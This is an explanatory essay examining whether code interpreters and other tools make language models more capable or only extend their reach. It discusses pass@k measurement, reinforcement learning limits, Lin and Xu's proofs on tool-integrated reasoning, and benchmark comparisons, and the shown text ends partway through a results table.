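# Do code execution and tool use make a language model more capable, or only more connected?

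## How a language model uses tools, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers now routinely connect these models to tools such as code interpreters, which run programs the model writes and return the output, and search engines, which return documents. People who build and study these systems disagree about what this achieves. Some think training data mainly fixed the model's intelligence before it had any tools. Others think tools let the model solve new problems and even improve itself. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what "more capable" means. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a tool can make a model more capable in one sense but not the others.

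### Weights, context and scaffold

Developers train a model by running it over enormous amounts of text and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the next token better. After training, the weights stay fixed, and they are all the model keeps of the text. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* points out that the finished model is only data, consisting of a network layout and a long list of numbers, and does nothing until other software executes it.

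Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls the facts stored in a model's weights "parametric memory" and describes them as a side effect of learning to predict text. This memory loses detail. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls it a "hazy recollection", as the blogger thezvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. The example was a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or more than 200 tokens per weight. Thezvi finds that ratio less dramatic than Karpathy does, since most tokens carry little new information, but agrees that a model answers more precisely about a text when the text is in its input.

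A model's context is the text "in front of" it, meaning everything it can draw on while it writes a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to working memory. Nothing carries over from one request to the next unless someone supplies it again. In one of Educated Guesswork's demonstrations, a user types that his shirt is blue and then asks what color it is. The model cannot answer until the surrounding program resends the earlier messages. This program, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and control flow.

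A language model can give better answers with the same weights if its context includes more useful information. *Large Language Models: A Mathematical Formulation* (2026) gives a small example with three problems, each multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit number. Without help, the model got two of the three wrong (for example, it gave 299 × 89 as 26,911 instead of 26,611). With a written multiplication method in its context, it got all three right. Three problems prove little about accuracy, but they do show that this kind of improvement is possible.

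### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the product of two 20-digit numbers, and the model has a code interpreter.

1. The scaffold puts the question into the context, together with a description of the interpreter and of the input it accepts. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, these descriptions use a syntax that the model met in training, and they take up space in the context like any other text.
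2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a tool call: structured text that names the interpreter and contains a short program, say `print(a * b)` with the two numbers typed in place of `a` and `b`.
3. The scaffold detects the call and passes the program to the interpreter, which runs it.
4. The scaffold appends the output, a number of 39 or 40 digits, to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer context. It writes the final answer or another tool call, in which case the loop goes round again.

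Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software executes everything, either on the user's side or on the provider's servers. Using a tool doesn't change the model's weights, and a new conversation starts without the results.

The model also cannot see how a tool produces its output. Educated Guesswork demonstrates this with a temperature tool that had no thermometer behind it and returned 25 every time. The model reported that the room was at 25°C. If the text a tool returns is wrong, the model's answer will usually be wrong too.

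The weights still matter at every step, because the model has to pick the tool, write a correct program, copy the digits and interpret the result. Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact call formats of some standard tools, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than equivalent custom ones. This makes the contributions of tool and training hard to separate, even in a simple exchange.

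### The two positions

On the data view, a model's intelligence is what training put into its weights. A tool extends the model's reach, as a telephone extends a person's, without improving its understanding. The model can use tools to get the product of two numbers, a document or today's weather, but it learned how to choose what to get and how to use it from its training examples. The title of a talk by Morris (2025), *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, states one version of this view, and the talk's summary adds that a model can read documents without learning to use them. On this view, a lasting gain in ability requires better data or more training.

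According to the tool view, we should assess the whole system. A model that can run a program, read the error message and try again may solve problems that the same model would never solve by writing alone. Educated Guesswork describes two independent routes to a more powerful system, a smarter model and more tools, and notes that a smarter model immediately gets more out of the tools it already has. Stronger versions of the tool view add that the system could use tools to raise its own ability, because programs can check a model's attempts and so produce new training data, and a model that writes code can rewrite its own scaffold.

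### Three senses of "more capable"

The weights alone are more capable if the model scores higher with every tool switched off. The model may still write out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), because the weights produce that text too. The model and its tools together are more capable if they solve problems they previously failed, whether the improvement came from the model or the tools. The system is better at improving itself if one gain makes the next larger or easier to get.

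Multiplying two 20-digit numbers separates these senses well. The task is awkward for a transformer, the network design behind most language models, because each digit of the product depends on many others. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) explains that the digit at position k, counted from zero at the right, depends on every product of single digits whose positions add up to k or less. For two 20-digit numbers, the answer's twentieth digit from the right depends on 210 of the 400 single-digit products.

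Frontier models now manage this by writing. On 31 October 2026 Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten language models 20 such products and, among other tasks, 20 sums of 1,000-digit numbers. The method section lists a plain question and a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply, and mentions no tools for these models. Six of the ten show the spread:

| Model | 20-digit products, of 20 | 1,000-digit sums, of 20 |
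|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 0 |

With a code interpreter, GLM-5.3 should get all 20 products from one line of Python, as long as it copies the digits correctly. The model can then do far more with its tools than without them, but its weights work as they did before, and the system is no better at improving itself because nothing from the calculation is kept. The same interpreter gives GPT-6.1 Sol no more correct answers at this length, though it would save a great deal of writing. It would also help Gemini 4 Argon with the long sums. Whether a tool makes a model better at arithmetic therefore depends on the model and the number of digits, however intelligence is defined.

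Training can produce the opposite pattern, in which a model improves without using a tool. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 in writing. It finds the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but adds them up to 4,858. After further training, it writes the same steps and gets the correct answer, 4,898. The improvement on this one problem came from the changed weights alone.

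Mohsenvand's own system doesn't fit neatly into either description. It starts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, the weakest model in the table, and adds trained weights amounting to 1.2% of the model. A scaffold shows the model three cells of a worksheet at a time, writes down the digit that the model outputs, and moves to the next cells. Together they get all 20 products right. The model produces every digit of the result, while the scaffold provides the memory and keeps the steps in order. The scaffold also depends on the added weights, without which the model passes only 12 of the 2,446 elementary steps. So there is no clear answer to whether the ability is "in the model".

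Multiplication would count toward self-improvement only if it had a lasting effect. The system might train on multiplication results that a program has checked, or store a useful program for later, and so get better at finding its next improvement.

### Two ways to change the weights

Two kinds of further training come up often in this dispute. Both start from a base model, meaning the model before that training.

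In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case, in which OpenAI's Codex was tested on 164 short programming problems. With a single attempt at each, Codex solved 28.8% of them before fine-tuning on functions known to be correct and 37.7% after.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the standard formulation. The model, with weights θ, produces an output y for a problem x, and an automatic checker returns a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ to raise the average reward over problems and attempts:

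J(θ) = E over x [ E over y [ r(x, y) ] ]

A language model can be trained to solve problems without example solutions, as long as a checker can grade its answers. For programming problems, the checker runs the model's code against tests. Code execution can therefore shape the weights of a model that never makes a tool call itself, which is one reason the labels "with tools" and "without tools" are ambiguous.

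Yue and colleagues report a widespread belief that this kind of training lets models keep improving themselves beyond the base model's abilities. They doubt this, and their evidence depends on counting success over many attempts.

### Why researchers count many attempts

The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that succeed:

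pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is the share of selections with no success. The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Take a problem on which one attempt in 64 succeeds. Pass@1 is 1 − 63/64, or 1.6%. Pass@64 is 100%, because a selection of all 64 attempts must include the successful one. By the first figure the model can hardly solve the problem; by the second it can. (The 100% describes these 64 attempts. If the true success rate is 1 in 64, a fresh batch of 64 contains a success only about 63% of the time.)

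A high k suits the question of what a model can do at all, since an ability that shows up rarely is still in the weights. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models at k = 1 but fell behind them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 points at k = 128. They concluded that the training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but did not extend its boundary. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a way past this limit, with gains at both pass@1 and pass@256, but the method adds guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the boundary. Because that guidance brings in outside information,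 the result does not show that a model can extend its boundary through its own attempts alone.

Scores at high k can overstate a model's ability, because the model may reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and with astronomically many attempts even random text would contain the answer. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems.

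A correct attempt among a hundred is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. The fine-tuned Codex of Chen and colleagues produced at least one correct program within 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems, but picking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability solved only 44.5%. Running the tests made the model's occasional successes usable without changing its weights, because it identified the correct programs wherever they existed.

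### Tests that separate the model from its surroundings

Since one score can mix all of this together, experiments need comparisons that vary one part at a time.

- Remove the tool. If a model trained with an interpreter still scores higher after the interpreter is gone, that part of the gain sits in the weights; researchers call it internalization. If the gain vanishes, it belonged to the combination.
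- Hold the tool fixed and change the model. In Educated Guesswork's thermostat demonstration, a small model had a working tool for turning on the heat, yet wrote that it could not control physical devices until the prompt reminded it of the tool. Running several models with identical tools measures how much of the result depends on the weights.
- Compare the sets of solved problems as well as the averages. Mohsenvand trained the small Qwen model to call its worksheet as a calculator, and on 1,069 grade-school problems it gained 139 and lost 201 against the base model. The average, 5.8 points lower, hides both movements. Problems solved with a tool and by none of the tool-free comparisons form the tool-only solved set, and that set means something only if the tool-free model has had many attempts.
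- Look for gains that feed further gains. A system that improves its own code once has improved. To show that it has become better at improving itself, an experiment has to let the old and the new version each look for the next improvement, with the same resources, and find that the new version does better.

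## The argument that ability comes from training data

The data view can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A model learns everything it can do from data.
2. Choosing a tool, writing the call and reading the result are among the things a model does, so it learns these from data too.
3. While the model is in use, a tool adds only the text it returns.
4. A model's intelligence is what it brings to a task, and text supplied during the task is no part of that.

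If all four premises are true, tools extend what a model can reach without making it more intelligent. The first three are factual claims, but the last is largely a decision about how to use the word "intelligence", since it counts only what the weights do alone as intelligence.

### Two cases for the primacy of data

The most sweeping statement of this argument is jbetker's (2023) short blog post *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, written after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. Over many training runs, jbetker varied the network design and training settings, but models trained on the same dataset kept converging on the same behavior. Large image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. jbetker concluded that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that a name like ChatGPT or Claude really refers to a dataset.

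The post gives no numbers, and its examples are image generators, which don't call tools. It also limits the claim to models with "enough weights and training time", which is a large concession because it means a model needs sufficient size and computation to learn what the data contains.

Jack Morris, whose talk on context and memory came up earlier, argues from history in an essay that appeared as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*. He counts four breakthroughs and pairs each with a source of data that developers had not yet used at scale:

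| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images |
| Transformers (2017) | text from the web |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) | people's judgments of which text is good |
| Reasoning models (2024) | "verifiers", such as calculators and compilers, that can check a model's output |

Morris says the training methods were mostly old. He traces the objective behind text prediction to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the relevant kind of reinforcement learning to 1992. He suspects that if nobody had invented the transformer, researchers would have found some other network that could learn from the web.

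Morris supports this with one experiment, in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer, in hundreds of ways. When trained on the same data as a transformer, the model ended up performing about as well. Morris infers that a dataset sets an upper bound on what any model can learn from it.

The experiment supports a weaker claim, that two well-tuned designs got about the same out of one dataset. We would expect that if the data were the limit, but also if both designs had a similar weakness. Reaching that result took a year of adjustments, so presumably many of the earlier versions learned less from the same text. The history is also ambiguous, because each new source of data arrived together with a method that could use it, and we can't tell from the sequence alone which mattered more.

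A more direct test would be to train the same network twice with the same amount of computation, changing only the data. Neither jbetker nor Morris reports such a test.

### Training on code is not running code

Code can improve a model in two ways that are easy to confuse. Developers can put programs into the training data, which changes the model's weights, or let the finished model run programs, which leaves the weights unchanged.

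The Codex experiments of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, are an example of the first. OpenAI's GPT-3, trained mostly on ordinary text, solved none of the programming problems. Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code from GitHub, solved more than a quarter of them at the first attempt. Neither model ran any code while writing its answers, and the testers ran the finished programs to grade them.

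This is good evidence that the right data can create an ability that a model almost entirely lacked. But the extra training also used extra computation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A programming test also doesn't measure whether learning from code improves reasoning about anything else.

### Can reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible source of abilities that did not come from example data, because the model is graded on its own attempts and is not given solutions to copy.

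Yue and colleagues argue that such training adds no new abilities, at least in the text-only form they studied. Their main evidence, described earlier, is that training raises pass@1, but the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. They also measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model, and found that the trained model's reasoning was within the range of what the base model already writes. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and with all of them pass@1 stayed well below the base model's pass@256.

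Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the boundary in their experiments. This fits well with the view that ability comes from training data, because the new abilities came with new data. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also fits this view, since its method relied on a teacher's guidance.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, both starting from the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used an algorithm called DAPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

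| Benchmark | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |
| MATH500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |

Imitation extended coverage on all four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reduced it on three and raised it on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. With a single attempt, however, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on Minerva, 40.8% against 36.0%. Wu and colleagues caution that they compared whole training recipes, so the table can't show which part made the difference.

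### The invisible leash

Wu and colleagues named their paper after a provable limit on this kind of training, which cannot reach a correct answer if the base model gives it zero probability. Informally, the model learns from attempts it samples itself. It never samples an answer with zero probability, so that answer never earns a reward and nothing raises its probability.

The formula for an idealized version of the training shows the same thing. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the base model answers problem x with text y, and let R(x, y) be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Suppose training seeks the highest reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best new distribution is then

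π(y|x) = q(y|x) · e^(βR(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here β sets how heavily reward counts against the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies q(y|x) by e^β for correct answers and by 1 for wrong ones. If q(y|x) is zero, the product is zero however large β is.

A small probability behaves very differently. Write c for the base model's total probability of answering correctly. After training, this becomes

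e^β · c / (1 − c + e^β · c)

If c is one in a thousand and e^β is 1,000, the model's chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to about 50%.

Real models are always in this second situation. Softmax, the last step of a language model's calculation, gives every possible token, and therefore every possible text, a probability above zero. Taken literally, the theorem rules out nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, below which an answer is too rare to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. This is a sensible change, but whether an answer is out of reach now depends on how many attempts are allowed, so it is no longer a mathematical impossibility. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

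Wu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They compared several models of 1 to 14 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, mostly with thousands of attempts per problem. Out of 3,404 problems, ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model with unusually long reinforcement learning, solved 48 that its base model had never solved and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Every model they tested lost more problems in total than it gained, though some only narrowly.

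The losses don't follow from the theorem, because in the idealized training it assumes, pass@k can never fall on any problem, for any k. Something about real training must cause them. One plausible cause is that a model uses the same weights for every problem, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. When Wu and colleagues drew 32 answers per problem, they also found that the trained models were more accurate but gave fewer distinct answers.

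One of the exceptions shows that whether training adds a new ability depends on how "new" is defined. In a puzzle about coloring graphs with 20 vertices, the base model for the first version of ProRL had a pass@1 of 0.000 and needed 4,096 attempts per puzzle to solve 90% of them. After training, the model solved 88% at the first attempt. Measured by the capability boundary, the base model could already solve most of these puzzles, but in practical terms the model learned to color graphs during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could perform the separate steps but rarely got all of them right together, and that rewards made the combination reliable. They also suggest that some training gains may come from writing answers in a form the checker accepts.

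The finding therefore supports a limited form of the data view. In these researchers' tests, text-only reinforcement learning mostly made existing abilities more reliable. But succeeding once in several thousand attempts is weak evidence that the data had already taught the model to do a task.

### Using a tool is a learned skill

There is better evidence for the premise that models learn tool use from data, some of it from a period when tools often failed to help. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reported more than 340 experiments at Google with models including GPT-3 and Flan-PaLM. The researchers put a few demonstrations in the prompt, without training the models to use tools, and let them call a calculator or a retrieval system. On almost every combination of model and question-answering benchmark, the tools brought no improvement.

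Scores were no higher with tools even on questions about obscure people and places or on difficult calculations, where one would most expect a search engine or a calculator to help. Some strategies for using tools also took up to ten times as many tokens as working without them. Jacovi thought training models to use tools was more promising, and developers have since made it standard practice.

These results are about the models of their time, but they show that access to a working tool isn't enough. The calculator was as accurate then as it is now, and the models gained little from it.

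A comparison of 14 recent models shows how specific the skill can be. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, gave each model 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a test of whether models call the right functions with the right inputs. Each model worked in two formats. In one it wrote each call as a block of JSON, a standard format for structured data. In the other it wrote a short Python program that made the calls. Eleven of the 14 did at least as well with Python, including all five Claude models, whose gains ranged from 0 to 6.5 points. The nine OpenAI models varied far more:

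| Model | Release | JSON, % correct | Python, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nov 2024 | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Aug 2025 | 66.7 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | by Jul 2026 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | by Jul 2026 | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | by Jul 2026 | 73.5 | 84.1 |

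The three models whose scores fell all wrote the two characters `\n` where a program needed a new line, and Python rejected the result. They did this despite instructions not to. This small mistake lowered their scores by about 20 to 27 points each, although every model had the same Python and tools.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the benefit of calling tools through code depends on a model's generation. The newest models gain the most, but GPT-5.4-mini fails while the older, smaller GPT-5-nano doesn't. Part of the gain also reflects a weak starting point. With JSON, GPT-5.6-Sol scores almost 10 points below GPT-4o. Even with Python, it scores only about a point above GPT-4o's JSON result. Averaged over all 14 models, Python scored slightly lower than JSON, at 77.0% against 78.6%.

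The difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-mini must come from the models themselves, since both had the same prompt and tools. Training data is a plausible cause, and Patel and colleagues suggest it at one point, but they did not test it and elsewhere leave the cause open. The test also covers only half of the skill. Its functions repeat their inputs back, so a model has to write the call correctly but never has to interpret a real result.

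### Where the argument is weakest

The text that people collect for training doesn't explain everything a model can do, because the model's size matters too. Latent Space's *Information Theory for Language Models*, the page for a podcast with Morris, lists among his findings that GPT-style models memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 31 gigabytes, and one with 0.8 billion could hold about 0.4. Memorization isn't the same as ability, but models of such different sizes won't learn the same amount from the same text.

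The amount of training also matters, even when nobody adds data. Wu and colleagues followed a model with 1.5 billion weights through 300 steps of reinforcement learning, during which its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Near the start, the model solved 13 problems that the base model had missed and missed 22 that the base model had solved. By the end, those counts were 5 and 61. Because both versions came from the same training run, data can't fully explain the difference between them.

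A defender can reply that the model was also learning from its own graded attempts, and that these are data. Morris makes this reply when he lists verifiers as the fourth source. The premise needs this broad meaning of "data", because it is false on the narrow one. But a compiler is a tool, and its verdict on a program comes from running or at least processing that program. If such verdicts count as data, tools can produce training data, and the data view no longer rules out that tools make the weights more capable. Later sections look at models trained on such verdicts.

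The premise that a tool adds only the text it returns is flawed because tools also perform actions. Patel and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make large numbers of independent calls at once. With JSON, it made every call when asked for up to 70, but failed completely at 100. With Python, it made all 100, since a program can repeat a call in a loop. The model didn't need to read any results, because the session ended as soon as the program had run. GPT-5.6-Sol managed 100 calls in JSON, so the obstacle was specific to the combination of model and format. What a system can do with the same weights therefore also depends on the format the model is allowed to write in.

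The text a tool returns can also matter more than the premise suggests. The leash concerns the probability that a model gives to an answer from the problem alone. A small model gives almost no probability to the correct product of two 20-digit numbers, but that answer becomes likely once an interpreter has put it into the context. The limit on the model alone then no longer describes the model with its tool, and the next section covers a proof of this. Yue and colleagues themselves name repeated interaction with an environment as one way training might get past the boundary they found.

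## What running code adds to a model's reasoning

A transformer does a limited amount of work for each token, because it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers whether the question is easy or hard. Many calculations run side by side within a layer, but when each step needs the result of the step before, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one token. A model gets past this limit by writing out intermediate results, which it can read back while it produces later tokens. Each written token adds another pass through the layers, so a chain of thought lets a model calculate for longer, but every step uses tokens.

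### The price of a written step

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare two ways of checking ten million cases. With an interpreter, the model writes a loop of a few dozen tokens and ordinary hardware runs it. The length of the loop hardly changes with the number of cases. Without an interpreter, the model has to write out each case, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens a case. The models in Lin and Xu's experiments could write at most 16,384 tokens per answer, enough for about 1,600 cases.

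Long calculations also go wrong more often. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right will finish 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

This comparison assumes that both models use the same method, which they don't have to. Suppose the question is how many numbers up to ten million are divisible by 3 or 5. A program can test every number, while a model without tools can count the multiples of 3, add the multiples of 5 and subtract those it counted twice: 3,333,333 + 2,000,000 − 666,666 = 4,666,667. Without an interpreter, a model can't use brute force but may still solve the problem, so the interpreter matters most when the model can't find a shortcut.

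### A proof that tools extend what a model can reach

Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool frees a model from the "invisible leash" of text-only reinforcement learning. They compare a text-only model with a model that has a tool. Given a problem x, the text-only model produces a text y with probability q_text(y|x), and the model with the tool produces it with probability p_TIR(y|x), where TIR stands for tool-integrated reasoning. The text y includes whatever the tool returns.

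The support of a model is the set of texts it can produce at all:

supp(p) = { y : p(y|x) > 0 }

The empirical support uses the small threshold that Wu and colleagues put in place of zero, written ε:

supp_ε(p) = { y : p(y|x) ≥ ε }

They prove that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of the system with the tool contains every text in the text-only model's empirical support and at least one more.

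To show that nothing gets lost, Lin and Xu argue that a model with a tool can always choose not to call it, and can then write anything the text-only model can. To show that something gets added, they use a random oracle. This is an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of m bits to every input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose a solution y* has to contain the oracle's output. A model with access to the oracle asks for the string. A model without access has to guess every bit, so

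q_text(y*|x) = p_TIR(y*|x) · 2^(−m)

If m is 20 and the system with the tool writes y* half the time, the text-only model writes it about once in two million attempts. An ε of one in a thousand falls between these two rates, and a longer string can make the ratio between them arbitrarily large.

The argument that nothing gets lost has a gap, because the theorem is about the support above ε. Being able to avoid the tool is enough only for the plain support, where any probability above zero counts. Suppose a model writes a certain correct solution 2% of the time, then gets an interpreter and uses it in nine attempts out of ten. The written solution may now appear only 0.2% of the time, in which case the model has lost it if ε is 1%.

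The gap closes if the model behaves the same with and without the tool until the tool returns something, because a solution without tool calls then has the same probability in both cases. Lin and Xu assume identical language models in the second half of their proof. But real models write differently when told about a tool, and training them to use it changes them further. Some do worse with a tool available, so experiments are needed to show whether a model keeps its old solutions.

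Lin and Xu also say their result strictly expands the text-only model's support, meaning the set of texts it has a nonzero probability of writing. That claim is too strong, because the text-only model could in principle write the same text with probability 2^(−m), which is tiny but not zero.

The proof also doesn't show that the weights hold more, since it compares the same weights with and without the oracle. The whole difference comes from the m bits that the oracle returns, and a slip of paper with the string on it would work just as well. A defender of the data view can therefore accept the theorem. It establishes a gain for the model and its tool together, in a case where the model lacks information that no reasoning could supply.

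Lin and Xu treat the oracle as an idealization of hash functions such as SHA-256, but the SHA-256 algorithm is public, and a model could work through it in writing given enough steps. The obstacle is the length of the working, which their other theorem addresses.

### What fits into a token budget

For this theorem, Lin and Xu count strategies instead of texts. Two texts belong to the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is feasible for a model M under a budget of B tokens if at least one text y′ that carries it out satisfies

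M(y′|x) > 0 and cost(y′) ≤ B

The cost includes the prompt, everything the model writes and everything the tool returns.

They conclude that, for any budget B, large enough problems have strategies that are feasible only with an interpreter. A written simulation gets longer as the problem grows and eventually exceeds B, while the program stays about the same length.

This captures the ten-million-case example well, but the program doesn't always stay short. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of linear equations with a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, which a single line of Python can solve. But the model has to type the matrix's million entries into the program unless they are already in a file or follow a rule, and typing them removes most of the saving in length. The theorem also puts no limit on running time, so a loop over 10^30 cases counts as feasible even though no computer would finish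 it.

The definition is also weak because, as with the leash theorem, the condition M(y′|x) > 0 rules nothing out for a real model. A network with random weights would have the same feasible strategies as a good mathematician's assistant. The theorem is about how long solutions are and doesn't show whether a given model would find them.

### Lin and Xu's experiment

Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter available. They tested it on two years of AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

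| Benchmark | Text, pass@1 | Tool, pass@1 | Text, pass@256 | Tool, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH (512) | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The model with the tool stayed ahead up to 256 attempts, unlike the trained models in Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments. On AIME, its lead at 256 attempts is only two or three problems. The 512 olympiad problems are more informative. The model with the tool solved 79 (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model solved.

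Chance alone would not produce 79 gains and only 9 losses. Some of these changes could still be luck, since a new batch of attempts can miss a problem that the model rarely solves.

It is unclear whether the tool caused the gains, because the two models may also have been trained differently. Lin and Xu trained a text-only version of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning and plot its accuracy during training. But in the pass@k comparison, they label the tool-using model "RL trained" and the text-only model just "Qwen3 8B".

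The scores suggest that this text-only model had no such training. In *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the original Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% on AIME 2024 and 52.1% on AIME 2025. After text-only reinforcement learning, it scored 66.1% and 56.1%. The text-only scores in the table above, 63.3% and 51.8%, are closer to the original model's. The 15.4% therefore probably combines the effects of the interpreter and the training.

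This may matter less at 256 attempts. If Yue and colleagues are right that text-only reinforcement learning doesn't extend the range of problems a model can solve, the original model is the stronger baseline there, and giving it that training would not have closed the gap.

The token limit may have hurt the text-only model too. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) limited Qwen3-8B to about 10,000 tokens per answer. On AIME 2024 it used 9,296 on average and scored only 44.6%, so many of its answers must have reached the limit before they were finished. Lin and Xu allowed 16,384 tokens, which helps, but a model that writes out its calculations will still reach the limit sooner than one that runs them as code.

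### Does code help only with calculation?

Lin and Xu asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate each of the 512 problems by how far an algorithm could solve it, from 1 for purely abstract problems to 5 for textbook programming exercises. The interpreter helped most with the highly algorithmic problems. But even on the least algorithmic ones, rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter led the model without it by about 9 percentage points at 256 attempts.

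Lin and Xu take this as evidence that the interpreter is more than a calculator. It may be, but the ratings come from another language model, and the difference in training could explain part of the lead. A computer can also still be useful on a problem with a low rating. These problems have short answers that a program can grade, and a model can sometimes find such an answer by numerical experiment where a person would need a proof.

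Bai and colleagues tested a different model and found more uneven benefits. Running code improved accuracy a great deal in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly at all in geometry. They attribute the small gain in geometry to the need to set up the right picture first, since an exact calculation doesn't help if the picture is wrong.

### What remains when both models get the same training

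In a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues trained text-only and tool-using versions of the same models on the same 2,795 difficult problems. They also reproduced the version of Lin and Xu's training method that encourages the model to call the interpreter early.

During training, a method called DART goes back to points in a solution where the model's next step was uncertain and inserts a hint such as "maybe using python here is a good idea." The model then writes a program, receives the result and continues from there. Branches that lead to correct answers earn more reward. In the tests, the trained model gets no hints and calls the interpreter on its own, about 10 to 13 times per AIME problem.

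Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in percent. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 64.2 / 79.3 | 52.1 / 69.2 | 58.9 / 79.5 |
| Text-only training | 66.1 / 81.4 | 56.1 / 77.0 | 59.4 / 80.3 |
| Lin and Xu's method | 69.1 / 84.6 | 61.1 / 75.0 | 59.7 / 80.7 |
| DART | 68.9 / 86.8 | 57.6 / 79.0 | 60.0 / 81.6 |
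| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 52.2 / 71.9 | 46.4 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 83.3 |
| Text-only training | 69.2 / 85.7 | 61.5 / 84.1 | 65.5 / 82.8 |
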